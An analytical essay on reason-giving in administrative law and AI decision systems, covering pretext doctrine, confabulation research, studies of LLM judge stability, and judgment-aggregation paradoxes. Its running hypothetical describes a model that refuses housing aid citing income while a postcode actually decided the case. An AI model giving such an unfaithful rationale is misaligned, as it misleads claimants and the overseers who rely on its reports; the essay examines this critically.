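*Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (Eidelson, 2021) offers a reason why the Court rejected Ross's decision even though he could lawfully have added the question. On the traditional view, voters and courts check officials separately, and an agency explains itself so that a court can see whether it reasoned properly. A court that found the explanation false would then look for the real reasons and ask whether they were good enough. Roberts instead treated the false explanation as sufficient grounds for rejecting the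 decision.

Eidelson argues that this makes sense if officials also owe the explanation to the public. People judge a policy partly by why the government adopted it, so a false reason shields officials from criticism they would otherwise face. Ross had defended the question on a more attractive ground, so a court that upheld it on some other ground would have let him avoid the political backlash.

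On this account, the pretext rule belongs with two other doctrines that force officials to take responsibility. One bars post hoc rationalizations, and the other counts against buck-passing, in which officials say the law left them no choice when they had one. Eidelson finds both in the *Regents* case. In the week after Secretary Nielsen filed her later policy reasons for ending DACA, no newspaper in a database of nearly 3,000 mentioned them, while the administration kept telling the public that the law had required its decision.

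The theory has weak points, some of which Eidelson concedes. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't mention political accountability, and most agency decisions attract so little public interest that officials face hardly any political consequences. One refusal of housing aid won't decide an election. But the claimant has a similar interest, on a smaller scale, in knowing the real reason, because better payslips may not help an appeal if the claim was really refused because of the postcode.

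The pretext rule also needs a standard for how much the stated reason must have contributed to the decision. Thomas would find pretext only where it played no part. Eidelson thinks that when an agency says it acted for a reason, it implies that it considered the reason sufficient. He imagines someone who skips a visit to a relative's nursing home and gives a contagious illness as the reason. The excuse is misleading even though the illness was one of the person's real reasons, because the person mainly wanted to watch television and would have gone if the cable had been out.

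The two standards give different results for the housing-aid refusals that cited income even though a postcode made the difference. The rationale would pass Thomas's test if the irregular payslips contributed at all to the refusal. It appears to fail Eidelson's test, because the payslips alone would not have led the model to refuse.

Eidelson points out that not everything that could have changed a decision is a hidden reason for it. The person in his example might also have gone if the relative had been in greater need, but the lack of that need wasn't a reason to stay at home. Similarly, this postcode may have weighed against the claimant, or it may have been neutral while a different one would have weighed in the claimant's favor. Rerunning the file with a different address would not show which. The distinction hardly matters for the agency, since its rule gives no weight to addresses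 within the district.

### What a reason commits its giver to

Schauer's 1995 article *Giving Reasons* begins with the logical point that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, an argument that *Thinking Like a Lawyer* restates. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. When the California Supreme Court refused to treat a sand pile as an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that tempts children onto land, it explained why sand piles in general did not qualify, so its reason also covered sand piles that no one had yet sued over.

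Someone who gives a reason is committed to it, at least presumptively. If you tell a friend that you support Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may ask you to support another charity that does the same. You can refuse by pointing to a difference, or because you have run out of money, but you now have to explain the refusal. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people may reasonably rely on the reason.

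Courts sometimes break such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court barred state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept homes from buyers of certain races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when courts enforce it. Applied consistently, this reason would also have covered wills with racial conditions and owners who invoked trespass law for racist reasons, but the Court was unwilling to apply it to those cases. According to Schauer, lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when a court will not follow its own reason in later cases.

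This test does not depend on what first caused the decision. The justices in *Shelley* may have reacted to the plain injustice of the agreements and settled on the theory afterward. The theory could still have become a real commitment if they had gone on to apply it. An overseer can check for a commitment by looking at what the decision-maker does next, without having to trace how the original decision came about, as checking for a cause would require.

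Commitments also have drawbacks. Schauer notes that a court gives up some freedom whenever it explains itself, and that a wary court may say no more than the case requires. Sherwin (2006) agrees with him in *Judges as Rulemakers* that one vivid dispute can lead a judge to announce a rule that works badly in other cases. She suggests that judges should decide on narrow grounds and treat new rules as tentative until they have proved sound in a significant number of cases. She also defends consulting precedent because it makes judges look beyond the dispute at hand.

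A language model starts each file without the reasons it gave in earlier ones unless the operator supplies them, so it cannot treat those reasons as binding. On Monday it may tell a claimant that a three-month average is the fairest measure of irregular earnings, and on Tuesday it may use the latest payslip for another claimant whose earnings are also irregular. Monday's reason reads like a rule, but it does not affect Tuesday's decision. A neighbor who reads Monday's letter and delays applying until their three-month average falls is relying on a policy that does not exist.

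The model also gives up nothing by stating a broad reason, so it lacks a court's motive to choose its words carefully. It may still give the same reason day after day because its instructions and trained parameters have not changed, but this regularity does not commit it to that reason in later cases. *Fox* requires a human agency to acknowledge and explain a change from its old position. A model's departure from its usual reasoning, however, counts as a mistake only if someone has decided to hold later decisions to the earlier reasons. The agency can do that by adopting the three-month average as its own policy and checking later files against it.

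### How well do people know their own reasons?

The law's reluctance to investigate causes would matter less if people could report them accurately. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot. In one study, researchers asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

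Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by drawing on general theories of what would influence such a choice. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported. On this account, self-reports can be right when the true cause is prominent and plausible. For example, an official who refuses a claimant with three times the permitted income, and cites the income, is probably giving the real reason.

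The experiments on choice blindness are more striking because the researchers knew the explanations could not be accurate. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described the first in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent including those they reported afterward. Many justified the choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

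Later work has qualified both results. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that position may have affected people's choice of stockings only indirectly. People who inspect identical items one by one may come to favor the last. If they then say they chose it for its quality, they may be correctly reporting their judgment, even though the order of inspection influenced it.

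Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. Participants detected 80 percent of the swaps for those choices, so people may be able to learn more about how they decided than they normally do. Officials rarely get such an interview, but unlike people choosing stockings or photographs, they often apply a written rule that narrows the possible reasons. The experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be false, but not how often officials' explanations are false.

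### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues drew on research of this kind. They worried that regulators overestimated how transparent people are and so held automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, as when an official says, "I refused because I believed the income was too high." The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behavior this way the intentional stance. Nobody asks the official to describe their neurons, so Zerilli and colleagues argued that explanations of algorithms should also give reasons rather than describe internal machinery.

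In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard. They argued that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. Their applications include automated transportation.

*Morgan* supports the case for equal treatment, since courts routinely accept officials' reasons without checking what caused the decision. But equal treatment would also hold AI to the limits on human officials, who may not contrive their reasons and must account for departing from them. Dennett's intentional stance is demanding too, because it is supposed to predict behavior. If "it refuses people whose income is over the limit" does not predict what the model does when the postcode changes, it is a poor explanation even from that stance. Zerilli and colleagues have a good argument against requiring a full account of the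 computation, but it does not justify a rationale that leaves out the postcode.

The reasons behind *Morgan* support a stricter standard for models. Questioning a Cabinet secretary takes up the secretary's time and intrudes on another branch of government, and nobody can make the secretary decide the same matter again with one fact changed. An overseer can run a model on a thousand altered files without intruding on anyone, and it is reasonable to demand more evidence where it is easier to get. The number of people affected also matters, because a caseworker's quirk affects only that caseworker's files, while a model's may affect every file in the agency.

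If a stricter standard leads an agency to abandon a model because its rationales are imperfect, and to give the work back to caseworkers whose reasons nobody tests, claimants may get worse decisions with more convincing explanations. There is a good argument for testing models harder than people, but a much weaker one for requiring a model to report every cause of its decision when no official could do so.

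### Sanctions, memory and responsibility

Another possible ground for trusting human reasons more is that officials can suffer for giving false ones. Eidelson notes that an agency that lies about its reasons risks losing in court, and that career government lawyers are reluctant to make false statements there. Ross's account began to lose credibility when his department, at the Justice Department's urging, filed a memorandum correcting its first version of events. In July 2020, government lawyers preparing to defend a ban on New York residents joining trusted-traveler programs discovered that its stated rationale was factually wrong, and the administration dropped the ban.

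In both cases, people with their own reputations to protect checked what someone else had said. But sanctions work mainly against lies. The participants who praised the wrong photograph were not lying, and threatening to punish them would not have revealed the swap. Having to give reasons may help in another way. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the common expectation that writing reasons and being accountable for them makes judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly. That would improve the decision, but not necessarily the judge's knowledge of what caused it.

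A fine or a lost case can change how a company or agency builds and uses a model, but the model has no career at stake. The people who do, such as the official who signs the letter, may know nothing about what caused the decision beyond the rationale the model gave. Ross's policy director could at least have testified about what he was told to do.

People can come to believe a reason that was untrue when they first gave it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their views had shifted toward the reversed answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had asked to argue for them. These arguments did not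 reflect what the participants had originally thought, but they influenced what the participants thought afterward. A model that keeps no memory between cases cannot change in this way, although an operator can imitate the effect by supplying its earlier rationales.

Responsibility is the easiest of the three to transfer from the model to a person. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that nobody can meaningfully sanction government action without knowing whom to attribute it to, and a signature at least settles whose decision it was. An official who tells a claimant that "the system refused you" is avoiding responsibility, much as Eidelson accuses the administration of doing over DACA. If the official signs the refusal instead, they can commit the agency to applying the same income limit to the next claimant. But the signature is not evidence that income caused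 this refusal. The official cannot honestly vouch for that without checking whether a different postcode would have changed the result.

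## How stable are AI verdicts and the reasons given for them?

A refusal letter based on one run of a model is less dependable the more often a second run would change the decision or the reasons. Researchers have measured such changes mostly in judge models, which are language models that grade a text against a rule. These models do a task similar to the housing agency's, since they read a document, apply a standard and return a verdict with a short justification.

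### Running the same file again

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge which of two answers to the same prompt was better. The model judged each of 50 pairs ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. All ten verdicts matched on 80 percent of the pairs.

The flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, averaged 6.4 percent across all items. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If nine runs give one verdict and the tenth gives the other, nine of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 20 percent even though verdict stability is 90 percent. On the ten items where the verdict varied, the flip rate averaged 32 percent, a little less than an eight-to-two split would give. The verdict never changed between runs on most items, so the overall average describes hardly any single item.

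Ayyagari then tested four judge models on much larger sets of items. Flip rates on items comparing two answers ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These may be underestimates, because the cloud platform could sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of rerunning the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, most of the noise canceled out in the totals, and the same models ranked highest in all ten reruns. Likewise, an agency could see a steady refusal rate even if its model would decide some files differently on a second run.

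Other studies have found similar rates. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on items chosen because judge models were likely to be uncertain about them. They repeated each request ten times, added random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, 2 to 9 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5 percent agreement over five runs for every combination of 12 models and three prompts.

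### Legal questions

Models are less stable on hard legal questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned real cases into 500 questions, each giving the facts and both parties' arguments and asking who should win. It found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 gave unstable answers even at temperature zero.

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes 12,000 tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, under settings meant to make the outputs as consistent as possible. Two responses counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion had the same meaning. The models were consistent 97 to 100 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, 17 to 61 percent when they had to apply legal principles to new facts, and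 less than 26 percent when they had to find and cite authorities. When the last two tasks had fewer and shorter subtasks, consistency rose to 62 to 92 percent for applying principles and 21 to 75 percent for finding and citing authorities.

Under the method behind the 17 percent score, two memos are inconsistent if they reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For example, both might find a non-compete clause unenforceable, one because it lasts too long and the other because it covers too large an area. The conclusion may therefore have changed in fewer than 83 percent of cases, but the article gives no separate figures for conclusions and reasoning. Research tasks also have many acceptable answers, since several precedents may support the same point. Still, the results show that stability on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to stability on work that ends in a reasoned decision.

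### Asking the same thing in other words

Claimants' files differ in wording, so an overseer also needs to know how wording affects a model's verdict. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), researchers asked models how ordinary speakers would understand a legal text, and found that changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

A judge model can change its verdict even when the prompt's wording stays the same. To account for this, *JudgeSense* (2026) compares each model's agreement across different wordings with its agreement across repeated runs of a single wording. Across 25 judge models and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, on the task that asked for a rating on an ordered scale, was about three times the next largest.

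Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Human checkers judged that 92 to 98 percent of a sample of the rewrites asked exactly the same thing as the original. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but changes on individual questions canceled out in that average. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B was equally accurate whether it was scored on its result for the original wording or on its most common result across all the wordings, yet those two results differed on 23 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, gave conflicting results on 8 to 30 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark.

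Larger models and models in reasoning mode, which write a long trace before answering, were more consistent on average, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency. When the same prompt is rerun unchanged, larger models can be less consistent. In the study of 12 models, the small Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The two findings are compatible because a small model may reliably give the same answer to the same prompt but still treat two sentences with the same meaning differently.

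The wording of the rule can affect a verdict as much as the wording of the file. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* gave models rules in Korean and English for judging emotional-support conversations. It also paired rules that had the same meaning but a different grammatical form. For example, one rule might require the helper to do something, and the other might forbid the helper to omit it. Across the six main models, the same model gave different verdicts under two such rules in 11 to 15 percent of cases. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so an overseer can detect errors without knowing the right answer. Different models also disagreed far more about negated rules, conditions and exceptions than about plain affirmative rules. This is a concern for benefits law, where conditions and exceptions are common.

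All six were low-cost models. They changed their verdicts between 4 and 24 percent of the time on short dialogues written to test borderline situations, with Korean rules. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model the researchers ran for comparison, changed its verdicts at most 3.5 percent of the time, though almost a tenth of them were missing. Most of the other figures in this section come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may well be steadier.

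### Steady verdicts and shifting reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala measured verdicts and justifications separately, using two invented but realistic human-resources applications. One turned feedback about an employee into a formal performance review, and the other turned a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement". Four models wrote 320 texts for 80 fictional employees and then served as judges. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

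Each judge model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions, and wrote a justification before each answer. Some questions had a definite answer, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words, while others called for an opinion, such as whether its tone was constructive. Each model assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero.

To compare the justifications, Shergadwala's program first reduced each one to its core claim. For questions about quantity it kept the main number, so "The text contains 155 words" became "155". For questions about whether the text included certain content, it kept whatever the justification had put in quotation marks. For questions about tone or style, it removed punctuation and common words and kept the rest. A small language model then converted each core claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning,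 and a clustering algorithm grouped the claims whose embeddings almost coincided. Reasoning stability is the size of the largest cluster as a percentage of the runs:

$$R_{\text{stab}} = \frac{|C_{\text{dominant}}|}{N} \times 100$$

Suppose a judge model checks one review against the 200-word limit 90 times. It counts 155 words in 18 runs, 156 in 16 runs and 158 in 14 runs, and the other 42 runs give various other totals below 200. The model passes the review every time, so verdict stability is 100 percent. The largest cluster contains 18 runs, so reasoning stability is 18 ÷ 90, or 20 percent.

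Average verdict agreement exceeded 99 percent for both applications and both types of question. Reasoning stability was only 19 percent on the question about the 200-word limit, but almost perfect on the others.

| Question for the judge model | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
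| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Does the career statement have a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the career statement mention at least two of the worker's listed skills? | 92% |
| Does the review contain a required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |

Reasoning was most stable when the evidence was a string the model could copy from the text. Word counts were unstable because models process tokens, not words, and have no reliable way to count. Shergadwala advises auditors to use ordinary code for anything it can verify, and judge models only for questions of meaning or style. In the housing-aid case, a conventional program could add up the payslips while the model interpreted an unusual lease.

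Even for verdicts, agreement was sometimes lower, falling to 88.6 percent for the small DeepSeek model on one question that combined several requirements. The study excluded conditional instructions, of the form "if the worker is eligible, do X", because a judge model given only the output can't determine whether the condition was met. Most eligibility rules have that form, so the 99 percent figure may not apply to benefits decisions.

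### The same answer in seven languages

Shergadwala compared one core claim from each justification, while Sun and colleagues compared whole reasoning traces step by step. They gave six models academic multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions that need common sense, and scientific calculations in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. For each pair of languages, they compared the traces only when both answers were correct.

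Their measure of step content, *S*, looks for each step's closest match in the other trace. It compares the sentences by their embeddings and rescales the result, so that 0 is the typical similarity of unrelated sentences and 1 is close to that of a sentence and its translation. If *P* is the average best-match score for the steps of one trace and *R* is the same average for the other, then

$$S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

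This penalizes a trace that omits steps found in the other. It ignores order, which Sun and colleagues measure separately with *τ* (tau). For every two steps in one trace, they check whether the matching steps in the other trace come in the same order, in reverse order, or are the same step. With *C*, *D* and *T* as the weights of those three results,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T}$$

A *τ* of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. If an English trace checks the payslips and then the lease, and a Spanish trace checks the lease first, *S* can be high while *τ* is negative. The last measure, *H*, is cruder because it converts each complete response into a single embedding and compares the two embeddings.

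Average whole-text similarity was high, between 0.77 and 0.86 for every model and set of problems. Step content scored 0.50 to 0.63 and step order 0.31 to 0.47. The gap between these scores means little because their scales differ, so Sun and colleagues also compared rankings. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity, 52 to 67 percent were not in the top quarter for step content. The figure would be 75 percent if the two measures were unrelated, so whole-text similarity carries some information about the steps, but not much.

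Bilingual readers rated whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 pairs of English and Chinese traces and 60 pairs of English and Spanish traces. Their ratings correlated moderately with similarity in step content and step order, but not with whole-text similarity. This is a good reason to distrust whole-text similarity, the cruder measure, though the traces they rated all came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

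Some of this divergence might come from the change in wording rather than the change in language. As a control, Sun and colleagues paraphrased questions in English for two of the six models and compared the traces for the original and the paraphrase. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English traces had more similar steps than the English and other-language traces did on average. Changing the language therefore adds to the variation that paraphrasing produces. The control did not include reruns of identical questions, so it can't show how much the traces would vary with the same wording.

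Sun and colleagues describe low step-similarity scores as "divergence, not failure", because two correct traces can use different steps. Low scores were still somewhat useful for finding mistakes. About 2 percent of the pairs of traces that agreed on an answer agreed on a wrong one, and the least similar quarter of pairs contained 44 percent of these shared errors. Most of this association disappeared when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. A low score is therefore mainly a sign that the question is hard, which may be enough to help an official decide which files to read first.

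### What counts as a different reason?

Shergadwala set a strict threshold for grouping justifications, because a looser one would have merged a count of 155 words with a count of 156. For the 200-word limit, this makes the reasoning look worse than it is. Both counts support the same ground, "the review is within the limit", so a measure that grouped justifications by ground would have given a score near 100 percent. But a text has only one length by any given method of counting, so at least one count is wrong. If the review had 199 words, the same imprecision could change the verdict.

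The low scores for style have a less troubling explanation. To show that a career statement was action-oriented, a judge model might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. Both words can be in the text, so the two reasons can be incomplete without contradicting each other. The strict threshold may also have separated sentences that made the same point in different words. Only the word counts, which scored 19 percent, have to include false statements, although the 35 percent score for style looks like a similar failure.

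A lenient measure produces the opposite error, making the reasons look more stable than they are. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) ran seven models three times on 975 problems at a temperature of 0.7. They compared the traces using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning. Average trace similarity was 0.82 to 0.93, but only 49% to 78% of pairs of runs gave the same answer. Şenol and colleagues conclude that the content of the traces is more stable than the answers, the reverse of the Stability Trap.

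The two studies used different tasks and temperatures, but their different measures alone could explain much of the conflict. Two traces about the same problem share most of their vocabulary. "The income is 1,950, which is over the limit" and "The income is 1,750, which is within the limit" would probably get a high score on a general similarity measure, even though they support opposite decisions. A similarity of 0.9 also can't be compared with 90 percent agreement, because similarity is how closely texts resemble each other, while agreement is the proportion of runs that match.

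Even a single measure varies with the number of runs. Reasoning stability on the 200-word limit was 33 percent in sets of five runs, 27 percent in sets of ten and 19 percent over all 90. This is partly because the largest cluster always has at least one run in it, so the score can't fall below 20 percent with five runs but can fall to about 1 percent with 90. A vendor that reports stability over five runs will therefore appear to have a more stable product than one that reports it over 90.

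Measures of verdict agreement have a related problem when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Statisticians often use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On one question in Shergadwala's study, raw agreement was 99.8 percent but kappa was only 0.52. If almost every answer is yes, chance alone would produce almost complete agreement, so a few changed verdicts lower kappa sharply. Both numbers are correct, but a model could reach 99.8 percent agreement by saying yes to nearly everything.

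### Does writing a rationale make verdicts more consistent?

Asking AI judges for reasons might be worthwhile simply because it can make their verdicts more consistent. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* compared judge models that returned only a verdict with the same models when they wrote a rationale first. With rationales, agreement between models from different providers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rules and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that came before the verdict. Weaker models became much less consistent on difficult comparisons, while the strongest held steady or improved. The benefit may therefore shrink as models get better.

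A rationale can make a verdict more stable without supporting it. One rule in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, written in Korean, was that a counselor must not finish the final turn without summarizing the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized it, but then ruled that the counselor had broken the rule. The model had applied the negative rule backward. An official who checked only whether the rationale was true would have missed the error. Greater agreement among verdicts also doesn't show that the rationales are faithful, meaning that they caused the verdicts.

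### How much do human decision-makers vary?

People also decide similar cases differently, sometimes very differently. TRAC, a research organization that analyzes US immigration court records, compared judges' asylum decisions over the six years to August 2025. The widest gap within one court was in San Francisco, where one judge granted 4.8 percent of claims and another granted 97.1 percent. In an earlier report, TRAC argued that differences in the merits of the claims could not explain gaps this large, and pointed to the judges' preferences.

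TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that the overall asylum grant rate fell from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent in August 2025. Judges who heard more of their cases recently would therefore tend to have lower rates, but this could hardly explain a difference of 92 percentage points.

Comparing that difference with Ayyagari's flip rate of 6.4 percent doesn't show that the model is far more consistent than the judges. The asylum figures compare different judges deciding different claims, whereas the flip rate compares one model with itself on identical items. Court records contain no equivalent of a rerun, because a judge normally decides a claim once.

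It is fairer to compare disagreement between human judges with disagreement between models. In Ayyagari's study, judge models from Google and Anthropic ranked the same ten AI systems on one benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet models ranked 18 to 29 percent of the pairs in opposite orders. An agency that uses one model for every file avoids differences between judges, but its choice of supplier may decide many borderline cases at once.

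The National Law Review article argues that people are inconsistent in identifiable ways, for example according to their politics, while AI is inconsistent at random. That describes reruns reasonably well, but not the effects of paraphrase, language and negation, which follow patterns that an overseer can look for. Human variation is easier to notice when each judge has a public record. The article cites a study of federal sentencing which found that, in 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months.

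*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) made the most direct comparison between people and models, with three trained examiners and 26 judge models grading the same 15 Thai bar examination answers using the same materials. Where the grading rules were explicit, all 29 graders broadly agreed. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the grader's judgment, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently shared the minority reading.

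On those questions the models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, but that doesn't show they were right. The examiners' disagreement revealed a gap in the rules that the exam board could have discussed and closed. A panel made up only of models would have given the board little reason to look for it.

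## When does a change of reasons matter if the outcome stays the same?

In the housing-aid example, the refusal of a claimant who earns too much and has sent no proof of residence is overdetermined, meaning that two or more independent grounds would each justify it alone. If five of ten runs cite the income and five cite the missing proof, the change of reasons is no evidence against the refusal. A court might treat a mistake about one ground as harmless, and an official could merge the ten rationales into one longer letter in which every sentence was true.

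Such a letter is impossible when the findings contradict each other, as when runs 1 to 5 reject the income but accept the proof of residence, and runs 6 to 10 do the reverse. All ten runs refuse the claim, but the income, the proof of residence, both or neither could in fact be acceptable.

| What is true of the file | Correct decision | Runs with no mistaken finding |
|---|---|---|
| Income over the limit, proof acceptable | Refuse | 1 to 5 |
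| Income within the limit, proof unacceptable | Refuse | 6 to 10 |
| Income over the limit, proof unacceptable | Refuse | None |
| Income within the limit, proof acceptable | Grant | None |

Whichever row is true, exactly half of the 20 findings are wrong, which is no better than chance, even though verdict stability is 100 percent. The refusal may still be correct, since three of the four rows support it. But the agency can't state a ground for it without rejecting what half the runs found.

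Short rationales can make the harmless pattern and the contradictory one look identical. A letter that mentions only income doesn't show what that run concluded about residence, so five letters about income and five about residence fit either pattern. To tell them apart, the agency has to record a finding on every condition in every run, even when the first condition settles the result.

### Counting decisions or counting findings

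Operators often try to reduce noise by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If the runs disagree about the findings, the result can depend on what the operator counts. Suppose the agency runs a file three times.

| | Income within the limit? | Residence proved? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Refuse |
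| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

A majority votes to refuse the claim, but a majority also finds that each of the two conditions is met, which under the agency's rule means a grant. This is the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager identified in courts with several judges, and their contract case has the same structure. *Paradoxes*, a short account of the problem, points out that the majority's conclusions are inconsistent when taken together.

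If the agency counts decisions, it also has trouble writing the letter. It can say that the income is too high or that the proof is missing, but either statement contradicts two of the three runs. If it counts findings, the letter makes sense, but the agency grants a claim that two of the three runs would have refused.

Unanimous refusals can have the same defect. List gives an example in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) that also applies to housing aid. Suppose the agency adds a third condition, that the claimant receives no other housing benefit. One run finds that the claimant fails only the income condition, another only the proof of residence, and the third only the new condition. All three runs refuse the claim, but two of the three find each condition met, so a majority vote on each condition would grant it.

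More runs can make the conflict more likely. Let *p* be the probability that a run finds a given condition satisfied, and assume that it is the same for both conditions and that the findings are independent. With many runs, most will find each condition satisfied if *p* is above 0.5. But a run grants the claim only if it finds both satisfied, which has probability *p*², so most runs will refuse if *p*² is below 0.5. The two counts therefore conflict when

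$$0.5 < p < \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$$

List shows that within this range the probability of a conflict approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. At *p* = 0.6, the calculated probability is about 12 percent with three runs and about 96 percent with 101. Real findings may not be independent, because an early mistake in a trace can affect both. Still, an agency can't assume that extra runs will resolve a close case.

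Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't fully solve the problem either. List and the political philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all voters equal weight, settle every question, treat all the questions alike and always produce consistent conclusions. Their proof applies to sets of logically connected questions, such as two conditions and the decision that depends on them. A group can avoid contradiction by voting only on the decision and making no findings on the conditions, or by voting on the conditions and deriving the decision from those findings.

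Which count is better depends on the model's errors. Suppose *p* = 0.6 and the claimant satisfies both conditions, so each run is right about each condition 60 percent of the time. Over 101 runs, counting findings grants the claim about 96 percent of the time, while counting decisions almost always refuses it. But suppose instead that the claimant lives outside the district and the model still accepts the lease 60 percent of the time. Counting findings will then usually grant the claim by mistake, while counting decisions will usually refuse it correctly. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, reports that legal scholars have found no clear solution for courts, and notes that the two methods always agree when there is only one judge. An agency that relies on a single run likewise avoids the paradox, but the claimant's result then depends on which run the agency happens to use.

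### How reasons bind later decisions

Even when the findings don't conflict, a different reason for the same outcome can change what the agency owes the next claimant. Legal theorists have worked this out precisely in two formal models of precedent, which are theories of how past decisions constrain later ones. In the result model, the constraint comes only from the facts and outcomes of earlier cases, while in the reason model it also comes from the reasons the courts gave. John Horty developed the reason model from a proposal by Grant Lamond. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) describes the problem as how earlier decisions can bind later courts and still leave them some freedom.

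Both models describe a case as a set of factors, which are relevant facts that each favor one side. Suppose a claimant submits utility bills (*p*₁) and a landlord's letter (*p*₂) to prove residence, but their driving licence shows another address (*d*₁). The official accepts the proof and gives the bills as the reason. The next claimant has the same kind of bills and the same licence problem, but no letter.

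Under the result model, the earlier decision binds the official only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must include every factor that favored the winner and add none for the other side. The new claimant lacks the letter, so the case is weaker and the official may decide either way.

The reason model requires the official to accept the proof. By relying on the bills despite the licence, the first decision ranked the bills above the licence. The licence is the only factor against the new claimant, so a refusal would have to rank it above the bills, and the two rankings would contradict each other. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines the ranking that a case *c* creates as

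$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{and}\ R \subseteq V$$

Here *R* is the reason the court gave for the winning side, and *X* with the barred superscript is the set of factors that favored the loser. *U* is any reason made up of those factors, and *V* is any reason for the winner that includes everything in *R*. In the example, *R* contains only the bills, so the licence ranks below the bills alone and below the bills and letter together.

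The official could have accepted the first claimant's proof for other reasons. The outcome for that claimant would have been the same, but later claimants with the same licence problem would have been affected differently.

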